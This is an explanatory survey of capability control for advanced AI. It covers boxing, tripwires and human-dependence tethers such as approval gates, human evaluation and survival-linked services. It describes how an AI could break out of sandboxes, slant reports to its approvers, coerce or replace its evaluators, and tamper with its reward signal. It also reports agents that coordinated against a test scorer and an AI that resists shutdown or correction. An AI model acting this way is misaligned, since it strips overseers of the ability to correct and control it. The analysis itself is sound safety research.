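# Keeping an advanced AI safe by confining it or making it depend on a human

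## What it means to confine an AI or tie it to a human

Capability control is the attempt to make an AI system safe by limiting what it can do, whatever its goals are. Some proposals confine the system and restrict its contact with the world. Others make it depend on a human, so that it cannot act, continue or succeed without one. Most of the writing on both approaches is about systems more capable than those that existed at the time, up to superintelligence. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought.

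Suppose a company builds an AI system to design medicines. The system runs on computers in a closed room with no internet connection, and its proposals for new molecules appear on a single screen, which a chemist reads. After every step, the system stops until a named employee, the approver, looks at what it would do next and types in a code.

The room is an example of confinement, which means isolating a system so that it affects the world only through a few controlled channels. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information or influence passes between the system and the outside. The code is an example of a tether, an arrangement in which an AI system cannot act, continue or succeed unless a human takes part. The company could use either one alone. If it used only the room, the system could work for months without anyone's consent but could not reach anything beyond the screen.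 A system restricted only by the code could write to every laboratory in the world, as long as the approver allowed each step.

In practice, confining an AI and tying it to a human overlap, because any useful confined system has a person at the point where it connects to the outside. The AI boxing entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, lists two challenges: keeping the system from interacting with the world, and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out. The person it would have to convince is the gatekeeper, a human, such as the approver, who decides whether to release a confined system or allow its request.

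Boxing and containment are other names for confinement, though usage varies. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" for anything that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, including other AIs that police it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses containment for tests on an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most tasks), where the results should be trustworthy as well as safe to obtain. A programmer who inspects the system's state should see the computation that took place, and the system should not be able to choose what she sees.

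### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

The usual classification of these methods comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party needs another to act in its interest. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), humans are the principal and the superintelligence is the agent. One answer to the problem is capability control. The other is motivation selection, which means shaping what an AI system wants so that it does not seek to cause harm even when it could.

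Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, reproduce Bostrom's table of four kinds of capability control:

- Boxing lets the system affect the outside world only through a restricted channel that its developers have approved, and it includes limits on information as well as physical walls.
- Incentive methods place the system in surroundings where cooperation pays, for instance among other systems of similar power, or under a scheme of cryptographic reward tokens.
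- Stunting limits the system's cognitive abilities or its influence over its own internal processes.
- Tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly run without the system's knowledge, with a mechanism that shuts the system down at signs of dangerous activity.

At the medicine company, the closed room is an example of boxing. Stunting might mean running the system on slow hardware, and a tripwire might cut the power if the system tried to open a network connection. The table has no separate row for tethers, which make the system depend on a human. The approver's code is a tether that narrows a channel, as a box does. A reward token that only a human can issue is also a tether, but it works as an incentive.

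Bostrom also lists four methods of motivation selection. Developers could specify the system's goals or rules directly, give it very modest ambitions, give it a procedure for working out the right values, or start from a system with good motives and make it more intelligent.

Some designs combine capability control with motivational control. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes a deliberately weak inner sandbox, so that a system approaching dangerous capability could break out of it, and the breakout would quickly lead to shutdown. The paper itself describes this as a mixture of the two kinds of control, since the sandbox works only in combination with what the system is inclined to do once it breaks out.

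### Why capability control is only a supplement

Kaindl and Ferdigg, who approach the subject from software engineering, found capability control attractive because they thought it would be much easier to specify than motivation selection. Engineers already know how to write constraints, and Kaindl and Ferdigg expected current practice to be sufficient for specifying these. But specifying a constraint is easier than enforcing it on a capable system, and Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection.

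An AI with no contact with the outside world would be safe but useless, so some contact has to remain. Babcock and colleagues consider the drastic option of letting the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. They judge that this would work but would severely reduce the system's usefulness and make it much harder to study. Limiting one system also does not limit others. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares capability control to slowing down research, because it holds back one superintelligence only until somebody less careful builds another without limits. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, because a limited system might do almost as much useful work as an unlimited one, or at least help people reach a more stable position.

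The growth of capability is the more serious difficulty. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that advanced systems might use strategies that humans could not have foreseen, or could not recognise while they were under way. Designers can block only the escape routes they think of. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom as saying of a superintelligence kept in a box that "sooner or later, it will out." Stunting has a plainer problem, since a system that is worse than humans at hacking or persuasion is by definition no longer a superintelligence.

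Some readers of Bostrom have found this exaggerated. In a mostly favourable review quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, Brian Clegg thought that Bostrom had paid too little attention to simply switching the AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Babcock and colleagues accept that operators can easily interrupt current software, but they doubt that the same holds for a system that understands its situation, because it can look for ways around the off switch before anyone tries to use it.

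Carlsmith's position lies between these and seems the most defensible. He thinks limits are most useful for systems short of superintelligence, whose strategies people may still be able to detect, and that such systems could help build the protections that stronger ones would require. In *Option control*, an earlier version of the essay, he complains that pessimism about boxing led researchers to pay too little attention to limits of any kind, especially for systems near the human level. His position comes with a condition he had already stated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), that anyone who relies on controlling a system's options needs security, monitoring and enforcement that scale with the system's capabilities.

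### Why a system with a harmless goal might resist

An AI that designs medicines would not need to be confined if it had no reason to leave. The worry behind both confinement and tethers is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals share some subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the usual reasons: improving itself makes a system better at reaching its goal, surviving with that goal intact lets it keep pursuing it, and extra resources help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, an early proponent of the idea, wrote in 2008 about a robot built to play chess: "Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off".

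Suppose the medicine system would find a working drug with probability 0.9 if every step went through, but there is a one-in-five chance that the approver ends the project first. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Getting her out of the way, or making sure she always types the code, could raise that chance by up to 0.18. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues more generally that the standing possibility of a human override lowers a capable agent's expected success at nearly any goal it treats as settled. The paper extends this to benevolent goals. An agent that aims at human welfare has good reason not to harm people, but it may still gain by managing the few who hold the override.

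The sum counts every refusal as a pure loss. But if the approver stops the project because the next molecule is poisonous, her refusal helps a system whose goal is medicines that work. Clark therefore makes an exception for agents that are uncertain of their objectives. Under certain conditions, these agents do better by deferring to the human, because they can learn something from an override about what they should be doing.

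Babcock and colleagues describe how a system given an ordinary task could break out of one restricted environment after another without any change in its goal. Their example is an AGI trained to get a high score at the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code, which they can use to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field. If the software around the game passes the score on in a wider format, a higher score is possible, and to reach it the system would try to get out of the game console's software and into the computer that runs it. If it succeeded, it would have broken out of two restricted environments and received an enormous reward each time. Depending on how the server is set up, it might then discover the internet and other copies of the game with low scores.

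Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes how far the thesis reaches by separating claims that other writers treat as one. That power would help an agent reach its goals does not imply that the agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Nor does pursuing some power imply pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the catastrophic argument requires. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours in order to run its trials. Thorstad put this idea to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One such conversation is weak evidence, because stating the right answer is easier for a model than acting on it in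 the middle of a long task with a score at stake.

Clark discusses a related result from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are drawn at random. Gallow finds that such an agent can be expected to be biased towards keeping its desires and its options, though this doesn't guarantee either, and he finds no such bias towards survival. Clark replies that stopping early hinders any goal that takes time to reach, but concedes that this only gives the agent an incentive to keep running and doesn't predict how strongly that incentive will affect its behaviour.

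These objections weaken the catastrophic version of the thesis more than the case for limits. Confinement is justified even if only some systems would do better on some tasks by getting around a limit, as long as nothing else they value reliably holds them back.

### From leaking programs to agents on the network

The idea of confinement is older than the worry about AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program without letting it leak its user's data, and described the channels through which a leak could happen. In 1993 Vernor Vinge considered confining machines more intelligent than humans and thought it hopeless. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) recounts his argument that a captive that thinks millions of times faster than its keepers could give them advice that would incidentally set it free. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a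 boxed AI in text chats and talked some of his human gatekeepers into releasing him. Bostrom's classification followed in 2014. This work was still largely thought experiments and role play, but by 2026 AI developers were running agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and often with network access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on a July security test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR judged that the main purpose was to find out how the test's scorer worked. Ten years earlier Babcock and colleagues had predicted that a system under test would probably try to pass, to take control of the test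 environment and to find security holes that would help.

### Enforced and factual dependence

A tether can hold for either of two reasons. In enforced dependence, the system could do without the human, but a rule, a lock or its training stops it from doing so. The approver's code is an example, because the system is able to carry out the next step but the lock prevents it. In factual dependence, the system would fail without the human because it lacks something only the human can supply. Suppose the company removes the code, but the system has no way to make a molecule or give it to a patient, and no substitute for either. It then needs chemists and volunteers, and if they leave, it can't learn whether a drug works.

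The AI has an incentive to get rid of the approver, since that would raise its chance of success in the earlier calculation from 0.72 to 0.9, but it has an incentive to keep the chemists and volunteers, because without them that chance would fall to zero.

An exchange in the comments on *Superintelligence 13 capability control methods* shows a problem with enforced dependence. One commenter proposed an AI that halts and waits for instructions as soon as it is 99.95 per cent sure that it has improved its objective by at least 1 per cent. Another replied that if the system's goal is still the whole objective, the halt is just an obstacle in its code, and a sufficiently powerful system would find a way past it. The first commenter turned out to mean that the next small step should be the system's entire goal. That removes the motive to get past the halt, but it does so by changing the system's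 goal, which makes the proposal a form of motivation selection.

It is not always obvious whether a dependence is factual or enforced. If the medicine system relies on a chemist to bring it journal articles, the dependence is enforced, even though she may seem to supply something the system lacks. The articles are on the internet, and only the closed room keeps the system from them. A dependence is factual if the system would still fail without the human even if every lock, rule and trained habit disappeared. The kind of dependence can also change over time. Today a company needs volunteers to find out what a new drug does in the human body. If a system could one day predict this reliably by simulation, regulators might still require trials with volunteers. The dependence would then be enforced, although nobody had changed the arrangement.

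## The ways an AI can be made to depend on a human

The approver at the medicine company gives permission, but an AI could also depend on people to tell it what to do, to judge whether its work has succeeded, or to keep it running. These arrangements differ in what happens when the human is absent, and in whether the AI actually needs the human or is only prevented from acting without one.

A prominent AI researcher presented one of the proposals in a short talk. Several others come from forum posts without peer review, some of which LessWrong's automated filter rejected. They are still worth examining because they state the idea of dependence more explicitly than academic papers do.

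### Approval

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a "leash" that would require an AI to get a human's approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or the firing of an employee. He assumed that developers had already learned to make AIs do roughly what people intend, but argued that once AIs outperform humans at nearly every job, companies will have strong economic reasons to let them make the decisions, since AIs think faster than employees and are easier to manage. Militaries and governments might do the same.

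A human's click on "Okay" would count as approval only if she understood the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits. Before ordering a toxic solvent for a new synthesis, for example, the medicine system would explain to the approver what the solvent does, what could go wrong in storage and why safer substitutes fail. Schulman thought an AI might have to teach a person a good deal of background, and even quiz her to check that she had followed it.

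Unlike the approver's code, the leash is enforced only by the model itself, and Schulman admitted that this made "leash" a slight misnomer. The system could order the solvent without asking, but it has been trained not to. Schulman didn't discuss what should happen when nobody answers its request. Taken literally, his rule would have the system leave the solvent unordered and carry on with everything it considers minor.

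Much then depends on which actions count as minor. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes one rule for deciding this, used in a system whose agents browse the web and handle files. A language model reviews each proposed action along with the history so far, and requires human approval if the action is irreversible, could do harm or could have a large impact. Sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, while an ordinary web search does not. The model is instructed to require approval whenever it is unsure. The rule is sensible, but the model can still misjudge an action and let it through.

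Other designs take part of this decision away from the model. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which software first blocks any action that matches a forbidden list, then allows any that matches a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a human. How well the gate works depends on how accurately it sorts actions by the damage they could do and whether that damage could be undone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate of this kind with five settings, which range from asking the user about every dangerous action to asking about none.

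Checking actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. If every purchase above £10,000 needs approval, an AI can place twenty orders of £600, for a total of £12,000, without triggering the rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem and recommends that an approval request repeat the user's original restriction word for word and state the combined effect of the new action and the earlier ones. It also recommends that the request show the exact action as monitoring software recorded it, rather than the agent's paraphrase. That last recommendation points to a weakness in requiring human approval, since the approver learns about a purchase from the same system that is asking to make it. If the system does better when she agrees, it has a reason to slant both its explanation and the questions it uses to check her understanding.

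Schulman called his idea "deeply flawed". He expected a lot of pressure to get rid of the leash, because asking slows the work down, and users of coding agents have since proved him right. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of damage that agents did to files, and finds that problems with the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the writer describes soon getting annoyed at approving commands over and over, and giving Claude Code blanket permission for many common ones.

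The 290 reports cover only cases that went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often people switch approval off or how often approval prevents harm. But they show that an AI can stop depending on a human without doing anything to bring that about.

Schulman thought regulation was a more serious problem. Once governments can require human approval, he argued, people in every occupation will press for rules that keep AI out of their jobs, much as a union lobbied to keep conductors on New York's subway trains. Regulators might then require approval where it adds nothing, even as companies drop it where it is needed. He still thought developers could start requiring approval immediately, because an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password already protects its user against phishing.

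### Instructions

Under an approval tether, the AI still decides what to propose. In some designs the human decides this too, and the AI does nothing until instructed. The pseudonymous author "M" describes an extreme version, the Fruit Bowl Theory, in the 2026 forum post *A Conclusive Model for AI Limitation and Human Control*. In its example, an apple and a pear lie on a table. The AI recognises that its administrator needs food but doesn't know which fruit he wants, so it remains in an "absolute waiting state". If he says "Get food", the command is incomplete, and the AI may only ask what he means. It moves once he names the apple.

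The post is informal, has not been peer reviewed and reports no experiments. It calls dangerous commands "mathematically blocked" but gives no mathematics, and it doesn't explain how to build a system that desires nothing. The basic rule is also harder to apply than the example suggests. "Bring me the apple" doesn't specify which route the AI should take, how fast it should move or whether it may push a chair aside. A system that asked about every such detail would never finish the task, so it has to decide some of them itself.

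The dependence here is mostly enforced, though it may look factual because only the administrator knows what he feels like eating. The AI can choose a fruit without knowing this. If he answers "You choose", it looks up what he ate last and picks the other fruit, or goes by alphabetical order if it has no record.

If the administrator is absent, the AI should in principle wait for ever. M does not accept that result and adds exceptions:

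- If the administrator is unconscious, the AI calls the emergency services.
- If someone attacks him, it puts its own hardware in the way, alerts the police and sends them recordings.
- In an earthquake, war or wildfire, when people in danger can't give commands, it leaves the waiting state to protect them.
- In a severe shortage, it blocks purchases that would corner the market and distributes goods according to biological need.
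- If a user repeats a destructive command, it locks all local systems and sends its logs to the police.

Each of these gives the system grounds to act without being asked, and most depend on its own reading of the situation. It has to tell an unconscious administrator from a sleeping one, and decide when a shortage is bad enough to override the market. Under the proposal, authorised experts such as doctors do the evaluation in a disaster, and their mandate lapses after 24 hours unless they extend it. But the AI itself recognises the disaster and leaves the waiting state. It also refuses software updates that break the laws of its home country, so its own legal reasoning could lead it to reject a correction.

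Several of the exceptions apply exactly when the human can't object. Removing them would not fix the design, because a strictly passive machine would let its administrator bleed to death. Anyone who builds an instruction tether has to accept either some harm the AI could have prevented or some actions nobody requested.

A more rigorous design explicitly allows the AI to take some actions that nobody requested. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes models with a single overriding goal, which is to help a designated human, the principal, to guide, correct and control them. Such a model asks for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. In one of the paper's examples of correct behaviour, an agent notices that the refrigerator door is open, closes it without asking, and then tells the principal. If he wanted the door open, he can still let the food get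 warm later, but he could not undo the spoilage if the door had been left open by mistake. In an example of incorrect behaviour, the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the usable tins to a food bank.

Potham and Harms care about whether the human can still correct the outcome, which is a more workable test than whether he asked for it. But their model would pass the test because of its goal, so the proposal is mainly a form of motivation selection. It is also still a research plan, and they have not yet shown that training can produce such a goal.

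An instruction can also outlast the person who gave it. If a director orders the medicine system to keep looking for a malaria drug and then dies, the system keeps looking, because it already has a complete command. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, considers software agents whose owners have died, lost the access keys or left the organisation that ran the agents. Current proposals for governing agents, such as identifiers, oversight duties and liability, all assume an owner who monitors the agent and can be found. The paper suggests that, over time, the owner's objective stops describing what such an agent does, and only the behaviour that keeps it running survives. An instruction tether therefore controls how work begins but gives little control over it afterwards, unless the permission to run also expires when nobody renews it.

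### Evaluation

Designers could make human judgement part of how an AI's success is defined, instead of controlling when the AI acts. *Amplified Alignment*, a forum post by an independent researcher, proposes this. The post is based on a paper that the researcher wrote with help from Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model. It has not been peer reviewed, and LessWrong's automated filter for text produced with language models rejected another version.

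The central idea, the Dependency Alignment Principle, is to build an AI that could never tell whether it was doing well without human evaluation. It would need that evaluation because of how it works, not because of a policy that someone could change. An AI that understood this about itself would protect people because it needed them, whatever its values. The researcher expects the effect to grow with capability, because a more intelligent system understands its dependence more accurately. Most limits on an AI get weaker as the AI improves, so one that got stronger would be very valuable.

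The principle alone would allow an AI to keep a handful of judges in miserable conditions. *Amplified Alignment* therefore adds the aim of improving human abilities. Nobody knows how far people could develop, so the AI could never be sure what it would lose if there were fewer of them. A further rule restricts the AI to measurement and leaves all judgement to people, because each judgement the AI makes for itself weakens its dependence on them.

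At the medicine company, the system might propose a molecule for chemists to test and then collect the measurements. A panel of doctors would decide whether the drug is good, and the system would succeed only if they approved it. If the panel disappeared, the system could still design molecules, and some might cure patients, but it could no longer succeed by its own standard.

The researcher's claim that this is a factual dependence is doubtful. A drug lowers blood pressure whether or not a panel approves of it. The system needs the doctors' verdict only because its designers defined success that way, and it would no longer need a panel if someone changed the definition. A defender could reply that the system would have no motive to change the definition. A comedian who wants to make people laugh needs an audience, and she gains nothing by redefining success so that an empty room counts.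 An AI whose goal really was a favourable human verdict would be in a similar position. But then its safety would come from its goal, and the principle would be another case of motivation selection. Developers would have to make sure that the system had exactly this goal, which is the problem that tethers were supposed to avoid.

Ordinary training practice is another reason for doubt. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually collect a limited number of human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to score everything else. Potham and Harms's training plan also includes scores from specialised models. If a predicted verdict serves as well as a real one, the medicine system needs its panel only until the predictions are good enough. And a model that learned from human ratings during training keeps working after people stop providing them.

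The researcher lists other unsolved problems. Until the AI understands itself well enough to see that it depends on people, it needs external limits, and the researcher calls this the weakest part of the plan and proposes to address it by releasing capability in stages, which slows development. Developers could not convert existing models, so they would have to start over while those models kept advancing. Even if all this succeeded, an AI that fully understood its need for human judges might protect them or look for a substitute.

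### Survival

Other proposals tie an AI's resources, or its continued existence, to the survival of people in general. One informal post on LessWrong describes a scenario in which an AI improves itself within hours or minutes, too fast for anyone to approve its steps. People would prepare by building a service that such an AI would find useful, such as a very large amount of ready-to-use computing power. The AI could break into public data centres instead, but the service would be easier to reach. The service would destroy itself if it detected that humanity had died out.

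To detect this, the service would combine many sources of data into a score for whether people are alive. One source could be traffic cameras, thousands of which anyone can view online. If everybody died at once, cars would crash all over the world, and fairly simple image software could detect the crashes. An AI could fake any single source, but the hope in the post is that faking thousands of them for a long time would take more effort than the service is worth to the AI.

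People contribute almost nothing in this scheme except being alive. The computers would run just as well without them for a while, so the self-destruct software has to enforce the dependence. Losing any one person changes nothing. If everyone dies, the service destroys itself, but by then that helps nobody. The software can protect people only as a deterrent, and only if the AI knows about it in advance and believes it will work. The score also measures little besides extinction, because traffic would still flow even if people had lost all control over their future.

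Under the proposal, the service therefore also questions the AI about its goals and decides which requests to grant. A commenter objected that this assumes too much. If people could tell safe plans for a more powerful AI from unsafe ones, they would probably not need the service, and if they controlled most of the world's computing power, they could use it to enforce a long moratorium on AI development. The author conceded that an AI that no longer needed the service would rationally abandon the arrangement, unless its goals had changed by then.

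Hreczuch's *What if alignment is not about control but about who reboots* argues that human civilisation is the only known way for an AI to recover quickly from a catastrophe that destroys a civilisation's infrastructure. An AI that took this into account would have a reason to keep people around as a backup. LessWrong's automated filter rejected this post too.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines a similar dependence, in which people restore lineages of AI systems (systems and their copies and successors) after failures. This dependence can favour behaviour that benefits people, but only if people preferentially restore well-behaved systems and the lineages keep needing restoration. Lineages that depend entirely on restoration can't outlast the people who provide it, while sufficiently autonomous ones can keep spreading as the human population declines.

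An AI that depends on humans for repairs would keep running without them until something broke. It would depend on them much less if it rarely failed or could restore its own backups.

### Mutual dependence

Most of these proposals make the AI depend on people and barely address whether people depend on the AI. Peace Treaty Architecture, an informal proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 without peer review, would make each side depend on the other. It is modeled on the Cold War, when two superpowers kept the peace because neither could safely eliminate the other.

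Under the proposal, the AI forgets everything at the end of each session. A human partner keeps a record of their shared work and passes it on to the next session, so the human supplies memory and purpose while the AI supplies knowledge and effort. Robot bodies are separate equipment that a session borrows when needed, so that no session builds up physical power of its own. If the partner leaves, the next session starts with no record of the project and can't pick up where the last one stopped.

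The proposal describes this dependence as unforced and cites a project of more than thirty such sessions with Claude. Those sessions show at most that the arrangement works while both sides keep to it. A text file that the AI could write to and reread would do much of the partner's job, so the dependence lasts only while somebody enforces it by denying the AI that file. The proposal also raises the concern that a partner who can read everything holds too much power, and suggests giving the AI an encrypted private memory. That would make the relationship more equal, but it would remove one way for the partner to notice that something is wrong.

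*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats dependence as a matter of degree. In its model, an AI is fully productive only if people receive enough resources to keep up their contribution. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the maximum, where θ is 0 for an AI that can do nothing alone and 1 for an AI that needs nobody. Suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources to keep contributing, and 30 per cent to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that leaves them 30 per cent can use the other 70 per cent at full productivity, while one that takes everything produces θ times the maximum. An AI that cares nothing for people therefore does better by leaving them 30 per cent than by taking everything only while θ is below 0.7, so dependence can stop protecting people's standard of living well before the AI becomes fully independent.

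According to Mohseni, two developments would end the dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. The dependence might never end if new tasks for people keep appearing. Enforced tethers can end much sooner, because someone only has to change a setting, a rule or a training run.

| Tether | What the human supplies | Who or what enforces it | What would remove the dependence |
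|---|---|---|---|
| Leash | Informed approval of consequential actions | The model itself, as a result of its training | Retraining under commercial pressure, or a model that treats important actions as minor |
| Approval gate | Permission for actions that no rule settles | Software around the model | A user who switches it off, or an AI that gets around the software |
| Waiting for instructions | A complete command | The system's design, by unspecified means | An emergency exception, or an old command that still applies |
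| Human evaluation | The verdict on whether the work succeeded | The designers' definition of success | A new definition, or a model that predicts the verdicts well enough |
| Self-destroying service | Being alive | The service's own software | Faked signs of life, or computing power from elsewhere |
| Restoration after failure | Repairs, restarts and replacement parts | Nobody, as long as the AI can't do this work | AI and robots that can maintain and supply their own computers |
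| Memory kept by a partner | A record that links one session to the next | Whoever denies the AI lasting storage | Storage that the AI can use without the partner |

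## Whether a dependent AI would protect the human or replace them

*Amplified Alignment* makes the strongest claim for dependence. It predicts that an AI will protect the people it needs, and will do so more reliably as it becomes more capable and understands itself better.

This is partly right. Suppose the chemists at the medicine company do work that no robot can do yet, but the system wrongly believes it could manage without them. It might lock them out of the laboratory and ruin its own project. A system that judged its own abilities more accurately would not make that mistake.

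The abilities that let an AI recognise that it needs a human also help it find a substitute. A manufacturer that realises how much it depends on a single supplier will treat that supplier well, but it will also start looking for a second one.

### When breaking free pays

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these two effects compare. A system that cares nothing for people gains h by working with a human and f if it gets free of the human. If it tries to get free and fails, people shut it down and it gains nothing. An attempt with probability p of success is therefore worth p × f on average, while staying is worth h, so the system stays dependent only while p is at most h/f. With h = 10 and f = 100, it stays while its chance of success is at most 10 per cent.

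Self-knowledge affects the system's estimate of p. If the true chance is 5 per cent but a crude system puts it at 30 per cent, it will try to leave and probably fail. A system that knows itself better will stay, as *Amplified Alignment* predicts. But capability also raises the true chance, because a system that writes better software, persuades people more easily and can run more machines is more likely to manage alone. When the true chance reaches 30 per cent, an attempt is worth 30 and staying is still worth 10, so even a system that knows itself perfectly will try to leave.

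The claimed trend could still hold if h/f rose as fast as p. A more capable system may well gain more from cooperation, but it would probably gain more from freedom too. If h grows to 50 and f to 500, the threshold is still 10 per cent. Protection is secure at every level of capability only if p stays at or near zero, which means that nothing the system could learn or build would replace the human. *Amplified Alignment* has to show that human judgement is irreplaceable in this sense, and accurate self-modelling can't make it irreplaceable.

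The model also makes dependence look safer by assuming that a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing. Suppose people repair the lock after a failure and go back to work, so the system still gains 5. It will then make an attempt once p exceeds (10 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 5 per cent. A system that expects its chances to improve can also cooperate now and leave later, so people can't tell from years of good behaviour what it will do once it no longer needs anyone.

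### Meeting the need without serving the person

An AI that depends on a human can stop serving people without escaping. It usually needs something the human produces, such as a verdict or a signature, and it may be able to get this without benefiting the human.

The version of the medicine system that needs a panel of doctors to approve its drugs could replace them with a model that predicts their verdicts. If the rules demand living doctors, it could keep three of them in a locked building and dismiss the rest. It could also coerce the panel, for example by holding back a drug that one doctor's child needs, because an approval given under threat still counts as an approval. Or it could shape the doctors' judgement by putting the benefits first in every report, recommending new members who tend to approve, and supplying summaries so convenient that nobody reads the trial data any more. The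 doctors would still vote on each drug and might not notice any change.

Closing off one of these options can make another more attractive. Counting only a living doctor's verdict makes the model useless, but gives the system more reason to threaten the doctors. Giving a large panel good pay and working conditions prevents neglect, but not slanted reports.

Influence on judgement is the hardest to prevent because the doctors, like the approver, get some of their information from the system. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study agents that learn what to aim for while already acting on what they have learned. Such an agent, if it learns from people, can gain by exploiting their biases. They suggest using a learning process that the agent can't influence. At the medicine company, independent staff would run the trials and report directly to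 the doctors. People already try to evaluate drugs made by other people this way, but it gets harder when the system being evaluated also runs the laboratory.

### Taking over the reward

An AI might go further and take control of the signal that indicates whether it has succeeded. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to do this even if its designers rewarded it for exactly the right things. Their argument is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers use to signal success.

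The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's observations so far fit two hypotheses equally well: its reward matches the number on the box, or it matches the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent starts trying to maximize the number the camera sees. The best way to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever is to protect the camera from everything that might disturb it, including people.

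In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must understand when a test is worth making. It must find the camera hypothesis about as plausible as the box hypothesis. A test must have little downside, and the agent must be able to gain enough power to secure the signal.

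Cohen thinks the argument fails for a chess program. "Winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a planet, a computer on it and a simulated game, so the program would never test the second. But an agent that works in the physical world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Such an agent would also use more resources if they could reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, which is why Cohen expects it to compete with people for energy.

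At the medicine company, the doctors' verdicts reach the system as entries in a database, so "the doctors approved" and "the database recorded an approval" explain every past success equally well. The Dependency Alignment Principle assumes that the system needs the doctors. But if the system ever tested which explanation was right, it would find that it needs only the entries. It would then have no use for the doctors, and it might treat them as a threat because they could correct the database.

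One interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that cancels it. He left open whether designers could make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent would never consider it.

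The hosts also mention the more basic objection that a trained system may not end up aiming at reward. If training on verdicts produces a system that aims at effective medicines instead, it has no reason to tamper with the database. But it also wouldn't need the verdicts, except as information about the medicines, so this objection weakens the case for dependence as well.

### How the proposers reply

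*Amplified Alignment* relies on its second aim, improving human abilities, to make replacing the human evaluators unattractive to the AI. The researcher argues that an AI would do better to invest in its real evaluators than in an imitation of them, because better evaluators give better evaluations, which improve the AI. The researcher is less confident that this defence is airtight than that the principle is sound. This caution is justified because the defence works only if the system's goal is to get accurate evaluations. If the medicine system's goal is approval, a more discerning panel makes that goal harder to reach.

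Other defenders admit that the dependence isn't absolute, but argue that people provide diversity, unpredictability and legitimacy that simulations can't fully replace. They may be right, but an imperfect substitute could be enough. In the model above, freedom was worth ten times as much as cooperation, so a system that lost half the value of freedom by using a poor substitute would still be better off without people.

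Hreczuch's idea of humanity as a backup is a better answer to the problem of self-sufficiency, because even an AI that can maintain itself might want help after a catastrophe. But the AI would need only enough skilled people to rebuild its infrastructure, and would not have to let them govern themselves.

The person who proposed the self-destroying computing service had hoped it would have to work only for a short time, while the AI was still short of resources. But the proposer conceded that the AI would leave once it no longer needed the service, and that people would have to keep offering it something of value indefinitely, which was probably impossible. The same problem applies to any dependence based on resources or labour, because once a system that doesn't care about people becomes self-sufficient, they lose their leverage over it.

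### Needing what the human knows

Dependence on a human's knowledge works differently if the knowledge is about what the AI should be trying to achieve. If an AI wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know what that is, it can't get rid of her without losing information about its own goal.

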